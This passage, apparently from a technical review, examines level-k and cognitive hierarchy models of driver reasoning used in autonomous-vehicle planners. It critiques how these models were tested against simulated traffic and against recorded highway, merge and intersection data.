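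The computation grows with the level and with the number of cars, so Tian and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it. Training only on copied examples was fragile because a small error could put the car in a situation the examples didn't cover, and one car trained this way failed to steer around the island of a roundabout. They switched to DAgger, in which the partly trained network drives, the full computation supplies the correct action for each situation the network gets into, and the network also trains on those cases. The final network chose the same action as the full computation in 97.8% of test cases. At four decisions a second, that would mean a different action about every eleven seconds, though many of these differences are probably harmless.

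### When the levels meet

Tian and colleagues simulated traffic with only level-1 and level-2 drivers, because laboratory studies, including Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, had found these levels to be the most common.

In runs with three cars, the level-1 cars gave way to a level-2 car and all three got through. Three level-1 cars could get stuck because each waited for the others, as happened at the T-junction. Three level-2 cars could collide because each expected the others to wait, with examples at all three types of junction. The same pattern appears in the crossing game when level-0 drivers always go.

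The engineers chose the starting positions in those runs to show the failures. They then ran 2,000 simulations of each combination from random positions and counted a run as a success if the car under study neither crashed nor got stuck. Success rates fell as the number of cars increased. They were lowest when level-2 cars met only other level-2 cars, and highest at roundabouts.

Two level-2 drivers always collide in the crossing game but often avoid collisions in the simulator, probably because the simulator includes distance and time, which the payoff table leaves out. One car usually arrives first, and a driver who replans every quarter of a second can respond to a car already in the way. So in many simulated encounters, who goes first may depend mostly on the cars' positions and little on the drivers' levels.

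Tian and colleagues argue that the collisions are useful because a level-2 driver pursues sensible goals but has a wrong belief about the other drivers, which makes it a more realistic hazard than a car that moves at random or tries to cause a crash. This is a fair argument for using the simulated traffic as a test, and it holds even if real drivers crash less often than the simulated ones.

### Where the aggression comes from

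Tian and colleagues call level-1 drivers cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive, but both have the same reward weights, so they are equally averse to collisions and equally keen to reach their destinations. They differ only in what they expect other drivers to do, and those expectations are built up from the level-0 driver.

A level-0 driver assumes that a crossing car will stay where it is. If that car is still ten metres short of the point where the paths cross, the level-0 driver carries on, as if expecting others to yield. The level-1 driver expects this and waits. The level-2 driver expects the level-1 driver to wait, and goes. If the level-0 driver instead stopped whenever another car was near, level-1 drivers would go and level-2 drivers would wait. Li, Li and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this dependence on the level-0 model in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments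 based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, where they call a level-2 driver aggressive "based on our specified level-0 model".

The stationary-obstacle rule doesn't always produce aggressive driving. A driver who treats a moving car ahead in the same lane as if it were parked will brake early and hang back.

The labels also don't establish how many steps ahead a driver reasons. The Michigan group left level-0 drivers out of its simulated traffic because they behave much like level-2 drivers. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) kept level-0 and dropped level-2 for the same reason. The same aggressive driver is therefore modelled as reasoning two steps ahead in one simulator and not at all in the other. If someone fitted such a model to real traffic and reported that 30% of drivers were level-2, we could conclude that about 30% tend to go first, but very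 little about how they reason.

### Working out the other driver's level

A driver with a fixed level does well only against the level below, so an automated car needs some way to tell which kind of driver it has met. Tian, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts*, had a simple method. At each step the controller computes what a level-1 driver and a level-2 driver would do in the other car's position. If the two answers differ, it checks which is closer to what the other car actually did. With *P* as the estimated probability that the other driver is level-2, the update is

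$$P_{\text{new}} = 0.4\,P + 0.6\,m$$

where *m* is 1 if the level-2 answer fits better and 0 if the level-1 answer does. The controller then plans as though the more probable level were certain.

With these numbers, the controller's classification of the other driver depends only on the latest informative action. Whatever its previous value, *P* is at least 0.6 after an action that fits level-2 and at most 0.4 after one that fits level-1.

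In 1,000 simulated encounters with level-1 and level-2 drivers, the controller got both cars through without a collision, a deadlock or a serious lane violation 93.4% of the time. When seven people each drove the other car ten times with a keyboard, the success rate was 88.6% (62 of 70 runs). The engineers suggest that people may drive more aggressively when nothing is at stake. They didn't test another controller against the same people, so it is unclear how much of the 88.6% is due to level-k.

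In one of these runs, a person accelerated to enter the roundabout first, realised that the cars were getting too close, and braked. The controller reclassified the person from level-2 to level-1 and went first. The person's depth of reasoning is unlikely to have dropped a level within a couple of seconds. The controller had detected a change from pushing ahead to giving way, which is useful whether or not people have levels.

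Li and colleagues replaced this rule with Bayesian updating, which takes into account how strongly each action favours one level over the other. Their simulated human drivers make quantal responses, so each level assigns a probability to every action. If *a* is the action just observed,

$$P(\text{level-}k \mid a) = \frac{P(\text{level-}k)\,P(a \mid \text{level-}k)}{\sum_{j} P(\text{level-}j)\,P(a \mid \text{level-}j)}$$

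The planner starts with a 50% probability for each of level-1 and level-2. Suppose the two cars are approaching a junction, and the levels predict the following for the next second (the numbers are illustrative).

| The other driver | If level-1 | If level-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 70% | 10% |
| Holds speed | 20% | 30% |
| Accelerates | 10% | 60% |

If the other driver brakes, the probability that they are level-1 becomes 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 87.5%. If they accelerate instead, it drops to about 14%, and if they hold speed, it moves only to 40%. In real traffic, the probabilities of each action change from second to second as the cars move, but if they stayed the same, braking a second time would raise the probability of level-1 to 98%.

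The planner looks three seconds ahead in one-second steps and maximises its expected progress while keeping the cars at least 6 metres apart, over all three seconds, with a probability of at least 99%. Suppose that going first would break the 6-metre limit half the time against a level-2 driver and never against a level-1 driver. The risk is then 25% at the start, about 6% after one second of braking and 1% after two, so the planner can go first only after braking for two seconds. The controller from the roundabout study would have gone after one second.

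In the simulations, the planner went first at a four-way junction when the other driver was level-1 and yielded to a level-2 driver. On a highway, it merged ahead of a level-1 driver and behind a level-2 driver. Li and colleagues named the method after the cognitive hierarchy because it plans against a mixture of levels, although it gets that mixture from observing one driver rather than from the shares of each level in a population.

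The simulated drivers have no adjustable precision parameter, so the unit of the reward (metres travelled, at the junction) determines how consistently each level behaves, and therefore how quickly the planner becomes confident of a driver's level. The tests don't reveal this problem because the planner infers levels with the same formula that generated the simulated drivers' behaviour. A real driver might be neither level-1 nor level-2, but Bayes' rule would still divide the probability between those two levels, and could put nearly all of it on whichever fitted less badly.

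Another limitation is that each plan is a fixed series of choices. The planner revises the plan every second, but the plan can't include "edge forward, then go if the other driver brakes and stop otherwise". Planning of that kind is called contingency planning. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive versions, which prepare for several predicted behaviours, from active ones, which also model how the other driver will respond to the car's own moves. Game-theoretic versions let each driver take the other's possible responses into account. This is closer to how two people settle a left turn, where one driver may edge forward partly to see how the other responds.

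### Later planners

Most later work has kept the basic design and tried to make it faster or safer. In *Intelligent Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Interactive Environments*, Yuan (2024) tested a planner for unprotected left turns at junctions without traffic lights. The work is related to a 2023 paper with Shan and Schofield. The planner treats level-0 drivers as aggressive and level-1 drivers as cautious, and it starts by assigning every other driver a 100% probability of being level-0. Because Bayes' rule could never revise that certainty, the planner instead adds a fixed amount to the probability of whichever level better predicted the driver's latest action, then rescales the probabilities. As the probability that a driver is cautious rises, the planner shrinks the safety margin around that driver's car.

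Yuan also had the planner ignore cars that don't affect its decisions. With four scaled-down cars in a laboratory, this cut computing time by about 50%, and the cars left the junction in the expected order, with aggressive cars first, then the planner's car, then cautious cars. In simulations with six and seven cars, it cut computing time by 55% and 63%, and no cars collided. Each decision in the seven-car case took at most about 0.17 seconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the older method. These tests show that the planner can run in real time, but they cover only a handful of scenarios in which every other car follows a preset policy, so they can't establish a failure rate or how the planner would perform with human drivers.

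*Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines level-k with a search method that samples possible futures, and discards unsafe actions before evaluating them. Lin, Wu and colleagues report collision-free coordination at symmetric junctions, with computation that grows linearly with the number of vehicles. Cars that all run the same software can use levels to break ties, whether or not human drivers reason in levels. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes planners that combine level-k with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

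*A social-aware game-theoretic decision-making model* (2026) makes more use of real behaviour by estimating drivers' interaction styles from recorded driving and feeding them into a level-k planner for left turns. The hierarchy of levels is still an assumption.

### What the simulated traffic can test

Tian and colleagues used their simulated traffic to tune a simple controller that follows a fixed path and keeps away from any car that is on a conflicting path and within a certain distance. They tried different distances in a model of a Los Angeles neighbourhood with four junctions and 15 other cars, running 2,000 simulations for each distance. They penalised collisions most heavily, then deadlocks, then low speed.

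When all the other cars were level-1, a distance of 6 to 7.5 metres worked well because they gave way to the automated car. The same setting caused many collisions when some or all of the others were level-2, so a developer who tested only against level-1 traffic would have made a dangerous choice. Distances between 7.5 and 11 metres did worst in every kind of traffic. Between 11.5 and 13 metres, the controller did well in all three traffic mixes, but at longer distances it waited so much that it often got stuck. The best range hardly depended on the mix, so the result is useful even without knowing how many real drivers behave like level-2 drivers.

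In another simulated failure, the controller stopped inside a roundabout for a distant car on its right. A level-2 car on its left expected it to keep moving and hit it, so keeping longer distances from other cars is not always safer.

Comparing different controllers in this traffic is less informative. Tian and colleagues found that a controller that estimates other drivers' levels did better than the simple one, and they attribute this to its more sophisticated algorithm. But the traffic contained only level-1 and level-2 drivers, the same two levels the controller was choosing between, so it had an advantage it wouldn't have on a real road.

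Two comparisons with recorded traffic used T-junctions from the public INTERACTION dataset. The first recreated two recorded scenes, one with two cars and one with three, and the simulated cars moved much like the real ones. One car in each scene was level-2 and the rest were level-1. That assignment fits any scene in which one driver goes and the others wait, and a model with a simple priority rule would also reproduce such scenes. The second compared average speeds. The simulated cars were slower, partly because some real drivers exceeded the model's 5 m/s limit, but speeds changed in a similar way as more cars interacted. The model's 95% confidence intervals fell inside those of the data, which were wide because there were only 56 recorded cases.

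Neither comparison tests whether the model can predict which car goes first. To test that, researchers would have to assign each driver a level based on behaviour before the conflict, then count how often the model's prediction is correct.

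## Level-k drivers compared with recorded highway traffic

The T-junction comparison used 56 recorded cases. Yildiz's group in Ankara has tested level-k drivers against two US government recordings of highway traffic, which cover thousands of drivers.

The Michigan simulators find a driver's best response by searching short sequences of actions, whereas Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, use reinforcement learning. They train one car on a simulated five-lane ring road, 600 metres long, with 125 other cars that all follow a level-0 rule. A neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the learning car the most reward, and the trained network is the level-1 driver. Albaba and Yildiz then give that network to the other 125 cars and train a new one among them, which becomes level-2. They repeat this once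 more to get level-3, the highest level they train. Each level took about 20 hours on a single computer. The method works in dense traffic because only one driver learns at a time, while the others' policies stay fixed.

The reward function adds bonuses for speed and a long gap ahead, and subtracts penalties for crashing and for effort. The effort penalty is highest for lane changes. The driver can hold its speed, accelerate or brake (gently or hard), or move one lane left or right. It reacts to up to nine nearby cars. One version of the network takes coarse categories such as "close" or "far" as input, and the other takes exact distances and speeds.

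The network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and the driver chooses by quantal response. The precision parameter starts at 1/50, which makes the choices nearly random, and rises to 1 during training. Drivers still make mistakes at this final value.

The level-0 driver brakes hard if the car ahead is close and getting closer, brakes gently in milder cases, accelerates when the road ahead opens up, and otherwise holds its speed. It never changes lanes. It is much more sensible than a driver who treats moving cars as parked, and it does most of what highway driving requires.

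### What passing the test means

Albaba and Yildiz compared the trained drivers with 2,168 human drivers recorded during 15 minutes of morning rush hour on US 101 in Los Angeles, and 1,835 recorded during 15 minutes of evening rush hour on I-80 near San Francisco. They used the US 101 data to set the ranges for distances and accelerations, but they didn't fit the trained drivers to either recording. This is a strength, because a model with no parameters fitted to the recordings can't have memorised them.

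For each recorded driver, they listed the situations that the driver was in at least three times and counted how often the driver chose each of the seven actions there. They then applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which adds up the probabilities action by action, for the driver and for the model, and finds the largest gap between the two running totals:

$$D = \max_x |H(x) - S(x)|$$

where *H* is the model's running total and *S* the driver's. The test then gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the driver really were choosing as the model does. If that probability is below 5%, the test rejects the model for that situation. Otherwise Albaba and Yildiz count the situation as successfully modelled.

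Passing therefore means only that the driver's few recorded choices don't rule the model out, as Albaba and Yildiz acknowledge. Suppose a driver meets the same situation three times and holds speed every time, while the model gives holding speed a probability of 40%. Under the model, this would happen 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so the model passes, even though it gives other actions a combined probability of 60% each time. The result also depends on the order in which the actions are listed, and actions such as "move left" and "brake hard" have no natural order.

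An earlier test on US 101, in *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues, 2019), also had the problem of small counts. A "dumb policy" that chose among the seven actions at random passed in a reasonable share of situations, because drivers rarely met the same situation often enough for the test to reject the policy.

*Predicting human behavior using static and dynamic models* (Albaba, 2021), a master's thesis on the same drivers and data, added more baselines. These included the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead, and MOBIL, a standard rule for changing lanes. The table shows the share of situations in which each model passed, averaged over drivers. The figures for random choice follow from the 2020 paper.

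| Model | US 101 | I-80 |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, exact distances and speeds | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Level-k, earlier version | 60.9% | 36.0% |
| Level-k, rounded information | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| Random choice among the seven actions | 34.0% | 14.9% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 17.7% | 4.6% |
| MOBIL, ignoring other drivers' interests | 6.1% | 1.9% |

The best level-k drivers do much better than everything else, but random choice beats both standard traffic models, which is strange for a test of realism. This is probably because the standard models put most of their probability on one action, so they can fail if a driver does something else even once, while a model that spreads its probability is hard to reject. The conversion also put MOBIL at a disadvantage, since Albaba had to leave out the car directly behind, which MOBIL normally takes into account.

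When the researchers counted only situations that a driver had met at least five times, the pass rate for the best level-k drivers fell to 72.7% on US 101 and 64.4% on I-80. The pass rate for random choice fell further, to about 20% and 6%. The lead over random choice therefore grew when there was more data per situation, although some of the original passes were due to too little data.

A level-k driver can pass without closely matching the recorded driver. In the US 101 situations where the best level-k drivers passed, the thesis reports that their probability for each action differed from the recorded driver's frequency by 0.10 on average. Over seven actions, this means that about a third of the probability was on the wrong actions. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because three visits to a situation can only produce frequencies of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

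Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the share matched by each level, so it is unclear whether the recorded drivers looked more like level-1 or level-3 drivers. The test procedure also doesn't specify which level's policy each driver was compared with. If matching any one of the three was enough, the level-k model had three chances to match the driver in each situation, while each baseline had one.

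The baselines include neither the level-0 rule alone nor a driver trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward but without a hierarchy, so the results don't show how much the levels contribute.

The test is also a limited measure of whether a model correctly predicts who goes first. It checks each driver's choices separately, so a model could pass for both drivers in a conflict and still predict that both will go. Highway traffic consists largely of following the car ahead, where drivers don't have to settle who goes first.

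### Choosing a level from moment to moment

Drivers merging from a ramp have to settle who goes first. In *Act to Reason*, Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) simulated merging on a road modelled on the I-80 site, with speeds and spacing taken from the recordings. They thought a fixed level was unrealistic because drivers adapt to each other, so they let the simulated drivers choose their level.

The method first trains level-1, level-2 and level-3 drivers in the usual way. It then trains another network in traffic that mixes levels 0 to 3. Every half second, this network only chooses which of the three trained drivers to imitate, and the car takes an action from that driver's policy. The choice depends on current positions and speeds, with no record of how the other cars have behaved, which keeps the method practical in crowded traffic.

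The table shows how often each driver crashed in 1,050 simulated runs.

| Surrounding traffic | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level below | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | – |
| Same kind of driver | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| Mixture of levels 0 to 3 | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% | 1.5% |

Each fixed driver does well against the level it trained on and worse against its own. The dynamic driver does well in both kinds of traffic it faced. However, it had trained in mixed traffic and the others hadn't, so some of its advantage probably comes from more varied training. Köprülü and Yıldız didn't include a driver trained in the same mixture to choose ordinary actions, which would have shown how much the levels add. About 90% of the level-1 driver's crashes in mixed traffic were into the car in front, so its poor result has little to do with merging.

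Köprülü and Yıldız consider the dynamic driver more realistic because it crashes less, but they didn't compare its choices with those of the recorded drivers. In traffic made up of other dynamic drivers, it still crashes in 1.2% of trips, or about one in 83, and each trip covers only a few hundred metres. Albaba and Yildiz cite a national average of two crashes per million miles.

The dynamic model also changes what a level means. In the original theory, a level-2 driver goes first because they believe the other driver is level-1. In the dynamic model, a driver uses the level-2 policy whenever it has worked well in similar situations, so the level is closer to a driving style than to a depth of reasoning. This fits the laboratory finding that people's levels change from one kind of game to another. It also makes a level harder to infer, because the driver may switch levels half a second later.

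### Why yielding doesn't reveal a level

Both Ankara models fix the reward in advance. Real drivers' payoffs are unknown, so different explanations fit the same data equally well (an identification problem).

In the crossing game, if level-0 drivers always go, a level-1 driver yields and a level-2 driver goes. Suppose another level-2 driver is nervous about crossing in front of other cars and values going first at −1 instead of 3. This driver still expects the other to yield, but yields because waiting is worth 0. An observer who sees this driver and a level-1 driver both yield can't tell which one is level-2.

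Noisy choices don't solve the problem, however many encounters researchers record. A level-1 driver with the stated payoffs and a precision parameter of 0.2 goes about 10% of the time. So does a level-2 driver with a precision parameter of 1 who values going first at −2.2. In a quantal response, choice probabilities depend only on the payoff difference multiplied by the precision, which is −2.2 for both drivers.

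Rahmani and colleagues also note that a small change in the reward weights can switch a simulated driver from yielding to aggressive merging. A researcher who can adjust both the weights and the levels can therefore explain almost any single encounter.

One way to separate the two explanations is to study situations where they predict different behaviour. If the oncoming vehicle is a heavy truck, a crash would be worse, so the level-1 driver should give way even more often. The nervous level-2 driver expects the truck to stop, so the severity of a crash should hardly affect that driver's choice. Another approach is to fix the payoffs using other evidence, such as how the same person drives when there is no conflict, and then estimate only the level.

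### Estimating levels and rewards together

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, estimated drivers' rewards and levels of reasoning from recorded merges. They used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. They assumed that drivers follow a quantal level-k model and that level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary. The reward is a weighted sum of progress, comfort and safety.

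The procedure starts with a guess at the weights and computes how a driver at each level would act under them. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each level for each recorded driver, starting from equal probabilities. Next, it adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely and repeats the cycle until the weights converge.

This is possible because all merging drivers share one set of reward weights and all drivers in the main lane share another, while levels can differ from one encounter to the next. The constraint is reasonable, but it partly determines the result. If one merging driver is simply more cautious than another, the model can represent this only as a difference in level.

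Tian, Tomizuka and Sun first tested the method on 30 simulated encounters between level-k drivers, and it recovered weights that correlated closely with the true ones. This shows that the method works if people reason in levels and the level-0 rule is right. They then trained it on 30 real merges from the INTERACTION dataset and tested it on another 15. The learned weights for merging drivers balanced safety, progress and comfort, while those for drivers in the main lane favoured progress and comfort. The researchers interpret this as drivers with right of way leaving safety to the others.

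They compared the model with two alternatives, scoring each by how often the drivers in its regenerated merges yielded or did not yield as they had in the recording. Their model scored 0.93. A version in which every driver reasons one step scored 0.73, and a model that fixes one driver as leader and the other as follower scored 0.60. In an example merge, both drivers in the one-step version yielded at first, much as two level-1 drivers do in the crossing game, until the merging driver ran out of lane.

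This result bears more directly on who goes first than the highway tests do, and it favours letting levels vary. But there were only 15 test merges, and the scores match 14, 11 and 9 correct answers out of 15. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers set each test driver's level. If they inferred it from the same merge they then regenerated, 0.93 measures how well the model can reconstruct an encounter, which is easier than forecasting it.

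The method assumes that a driver keeps one level throughout a merge. In the recordings, however, the researchers noticed that drivers sometimes seemed to compete for a higher level at the start to gain an advantage. Albaba's thesis includes a model that allows this by treating the level as a number that moves towards an assumed final value during the encounter, and updating the estimate after every action. In a trial on two merges from the I-80 data, predictions improved when Albaba gave the level more freedom to move, although the more freely a level can change, the less it can reveal about the driver.

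### How many drivers are at each level

A developer filling a simulator with level-k drivers would need to know what proportion of drivers to assign to each level. In their April 2026 survey, Rahmani and colleagues suggest future work on models that learn the distribution of reasoning depths from observed interactions. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun had computed probabilities of levels for individual drivers five years earlier, but they didn't report the overall proportions, and 45 merges would be too few to establish them.

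In related work, Lian and colleagues fitted payoff weights and bounded rationality to recorded left turns, but they used a quantal response equilibrium, which has no levels of reasoning.

*Choose Your Game Wisely* (August 2026) doesn't model drivers' reasoning. It measures when one vehicle in a recorded interaction begins to respond to another, and whether the order of responses stays stable. It finds that some interactions are concurrent, some are sequential and some keep a persistent leader and follower. A driver who moves after seeing the other commit doesn't need to guess what the other will do, so that driver's yielding shouldn't be counted as evidence of level-1 reasoning. An estimate of the proportion of drivers at each level would first have to separate out such encounters.

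## Tests against recorded driving at intersections

Drivers routinely come into conflict over who goes first at intersections with turning traffic, but such conflicts are rare in highway recordings. Sarkar and Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, used a drone to film a busy signalised intersection in Waterloo, Canada, at midday. The recording, which they made public, contains the paths of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. They used it to compare 25 models of how drivers decide.

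### Choosing a manoeuvre, then a trajectory

Sarkar and Czarnecki started a new game every second for each car turning left or right, which gave them 12,526 games. The other players are the cars in lanes that cross the turning car's lane, and the cars directly ahead of those. Pedestrians affect the payoffs but are not players.

Each driver chooses a manoeuvre and then a trajectory that carries it out. A turning driver might wait for oncoming traffic, make the turn, or follow the car ahead into the intersection. Every manoeuvre has a normal version and an aggressive one, which involves accelerating or braking at 2 m/s² or more.

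For example, the turning driver can go or wait, and the oncoming driver can slow down or keep going. For each of the four combinations, the model compares trajectories that fit the two manoeuvres and keeps the payoffs of one representative pair. It puts these payoffs in a table like the one for the crossing game and solves the resulting game. This reflects the idea that drivers think hard about whether to go but little about their exact path and speed.

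The payoff is a weighted sum of three scores. The safety score falls from 1 towards −1 as the smallest gap to another vehicle shrinks. The pedestrian score is 1 if the driver respects pedestrians' right of way and −1 otherwise. The progress score is the distance covered in five seconds divided by 100 metres, capped at 1. Sarkar and Czarnecki used weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for every driver. Covering an extra 40 metres therefore makes up for a fall of 0.4 in the safety score. A driver in a great hurry would accept a smaller gap for the same progress, but the model can only treat that choice as an error.

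The models also differ in what drivers imagine the other cars might do. Some include only one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre. Others add the extremes that the lane and the car's limits allow, or random variations on the typical trajectory. Drivers then compare trajectories by their best possible outcome (optimists) or their worst (pessimists), the two rules of thumb from the discussion of level-0.

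The 25 models fall into three families, according to how drivers choose the manoeuvre:

- In ten models, every driver is level-0 and applies the optimist's or the pessimist's rule, with noise.
- In another ten, some drivers are level-0 and the rest are level-1. The level-1 drivers make quantal responses to level-0 drivers, whom they expect to apply the rule without mistakes.
- In the remaining five, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium in which everyone picks a definite action, but sometimes miss it.

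In these noisy Nash models, the probability of an action is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(-\lambda\, L(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\lambda\, L(a'))}$$

where *L(a)* is the payoff a driver loses by choosing *a* instead of the equilibrium action, while the others keep to the equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, *L(a)* is the smallest of these losses. In a quantal response equilibrium, drivers allow for each other's mistakes, but here they don't.

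### The noisy Nash result

Sarkar and Czarnecki found that noisy Nash models fitted the recorded manoeuvres best, as measured by the Akaike information criterion (AIC). AIC measures how likely a model makes the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The two lowest scores, about −268 and −264, came from noisy Nash models in which drivers consider the extremes of what other cars might do.

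The researchers also estimated each model on a random three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 30 times. The noisy Nash models again predicted best, except when they assumed that drivers imagine only one trajectory per manoeuvre. That version made the worst predictions of all 25 models. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore advise that an automated car without the computing power to consider more trajectories should assume level-0 or level-1 drivers.

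About half of the drivers in the mixed models were level-1. The paper gives their share as 52%, but its formula uses the same symbol for the level-0 share, so the level-1 share could instead be 48%. No model included drivers above level-1, so the study doesn't test the mixture of cautious level-1 and aggressive level-2 drivers used in the Michigan simulators.

Precision depended more on the situation than on the choice of model. Sarkar and Czarnecki let the precision parameter, which is higher when drivers' choices are closer to the model's solution, vary with circumstances such as the car's speed, the traffic light and the stage of the turn. Average precision across the 25 models ranged from 174 to 861 for cars already making a right turn, but from 12.5 to 27.7 for cars about to make a left turn. The lowest average for right turns was therefore about six times the highest for drivers preparing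 to turn left, which is when they have to settle who goes first. Part of this gap may come from the payoffs, because no choice can be much worse than another when all the available actions are worth about the same.

The study's error measure also gives noisy Nash an advantage whenever a game has two equilibria. In the crossing game, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to the other, so *L* is 0 for both actions. The model then gives each driver a 50% chance of going, whatever the precision, so it doesn't predict who goes first. But Sarkar and Czarnecki compare each driver with the nearest equilibrium, so neither action counts as an error. Even if both drivers went, each would count as playing an equilibrium. A level-1 model usually predicts one action, so the other counts as an error.

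The size of this advantage depends on how many of the recorded games have several equilibria, which the paper doesn't report. Most games in a later set, recorded at the same intersection and two other sites, had a single equilibrium, but a significant number had more than one.

### Traffic rules as level-0

Sarkar (2022) repeated the comparison with 30 models in a doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, and found that a different model performed best. In the five new models, drivers believe that everyone else will obey the traffic rules, and they make quantal responses to that belief. Rule-followers are level-0, so the modelled drivers are all level-1. At a left turn, the turning driver expects the oncoming car to keep going, and the oncoming driver expects the turning car to wait.

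The best of these models had an AIC of −225, compared with about −157 for the best mixture of ordinary level-0 and level-1 drivers and about −103 for the best noisy Nash model. The noisy Nash scores had changed a great deal since the first study, although both studies used the same recording and basic design. Among other changes, the thesis sets the safe distance between cars by the type of possible collision, while the earlier paper set it by the type of turn. Scores from the two studies aren't comparable, but the reversal suggests that the models' ranking depends on details that have little to do with how people reason.

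The thesis result gives level-k limited support, since one step of reasoning about rule-following drivers fitted better than equilibrium. But in Sarkar's tests, a model in which drivers obey the rules without reasoning about anyone predicted the right manoeuvre 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the best level-1 model, when both used one trajectory per manoeuvre. Accuracy and AIC can disagree because AIC, as the thesis computes it, depends on how much payoff a wrong prediction loses. It penalises a wrong prediction lightly if the predicted manoeuvre is worth nearly as much as the right one.

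Sarkar attributes the success of plain rule-following to the many moments in the recording when drivers don't need to think about each other, for example while a car is still approaching the intersection. This is probably part of the reason, but the rules also did better than the game models at predicting whether a driver would wait for oncoming vehicles, the decision that level-k is supposed to explain. The game models did better at predicting whether a driver would follow the car ahead into the intersection.

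### How drivers weigh safety against progress

The fixed weights are the weakest assumption in both comparisons, because drivers surely differ in how much risk they accept to save time. Sarkar next asked which weights would make each driver's recorded action the best one. The thesis does this only for encounters with a real conflict where the drivers' only options are to wait or proceed. These encounters give 1,667 games at the Waterloo intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing.

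In one example from the thesis, a driver is turning right while another car approaches and speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − *w* the weight on progress, then

- waiting is worth 0.5*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.4*w*
- turning is worth −0.9*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 − 1.9*w*

Waiting is therefore better than turning only if *w* is above about 0.39, so a driver who waited could have had any weight from about 0.39 to 1.

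In all three places, Sarkar could find weights that explained every recorded action, whether the model assumed that drivers play an equilibrium or that they ignore each other's interests. Because the method explains every action under both assumptions, it can't help to choose between them, so the identification problem also arises in recorded data.

The estimated weights clustered near 0 and 1, which Sarkar interprets as a sign that drivers care about either safety or progress at a given moment and rarely balance the two. The estimation method may produce much of this pattern. When a range of weights would explain an action, the procedure for the equilibrium model picks the weight that gives the chosen action its highest payoff. Payoffs are linear in the weight, so the highest is always at one end of the range. In the example, a driver who waited gets a safety weight of 1 and a driver who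 turned gets 0, so the weight adds little information beyond the action itself.

Sarkar also trained a regression tree to predict the weights for new encounters from the car's speed, the driving task, the scene and the reasoning model. The typical error was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every weight were 0 or 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.5. Models with the predicted weights were consistently more accurate than models that weighted safety and progress equally. They were especially good at identifying which oncoming drivers at the intersection would keep going. But if the weight mostly encodes the action, the tree is predicting the action from speed, and the game may add little. The thesis compares the game models with each other and with plain rule-following, which did worse in these conflicts than in the full recording. Comparing them with a classifier that predicts directly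 from speed whether a car will go would better test what the game contributes.

The thesis tries another way of combining the two goals that leaves more room for failure. Each driver has a safety threshold between −1 and 1. The driver values an action only for its safety if its safety score is at or below the threshold, and only for its progress if the score is above it. In the example, waiting scores higher than turning unless the threshold is below −0.9, so only an extremely reckless driver would turn.

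The threshold models can't explain every action. At the intersection, Sarkar found a suitable threshold for 68% of the games if drivers play an equilibrium and for 72% if they are level-0 optimists or pessimists. At the roundabout, he found one for 97% under equilibrium and 57% under both level-0 rules. The roundabout difference is the thesis's best evidence that drivers take each other into account, but it doesn't extend to intersections. The equilibrium version also checks only whether a driver responded well to what the other driver actually did, so a driver who simply reacted to a car that had already committed would pass.

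How the goals are combined can remove the conflict over who goes first. Using thresholds, Sarkar found that almost all the games at the roundabout and the crossing had an outcome that was best for both road users, whereas in the crossing game each driver most wants to go first. When both road users prefer the same outcome, most models predict it, so we can't use recordings to tell the models apart.

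### A level-0 driver with two modes

*Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) models a turn as a six-second game with a decision every two seconds, so that drivers can respond to each other during the turn. Its data are 1,678 games between a turning car and an oncoming one, with 1,414 extracted from the Waterloo recording and 264 from inD, a public set of drone recordings of intersections in Germany.

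In this model, each driver has a type, a number from −1 to 1 that gives the level of safety the driver is comfortable with. The researchers allow five values, in steps of 0.5. They thought it implausible that real drivers would stick to a simple level-0 rule for a whole encounter, so their level-0 drivers are automata, machines that switch between two states, "wait" and "proceed", according to the situation. The automaton comes in two versions:

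- The accommodating driver waits as long as some way of waiting is safe enough for their type, and otherwise proceeds.
- The non-accommodating driver proceeds as long as some way of proceeding is safe enough, and otherwise waits.

Neither kind of driver considers what the other driver wants, so both are still level-0. But their behaviour can change during the encounter as the gap between the cars changes.

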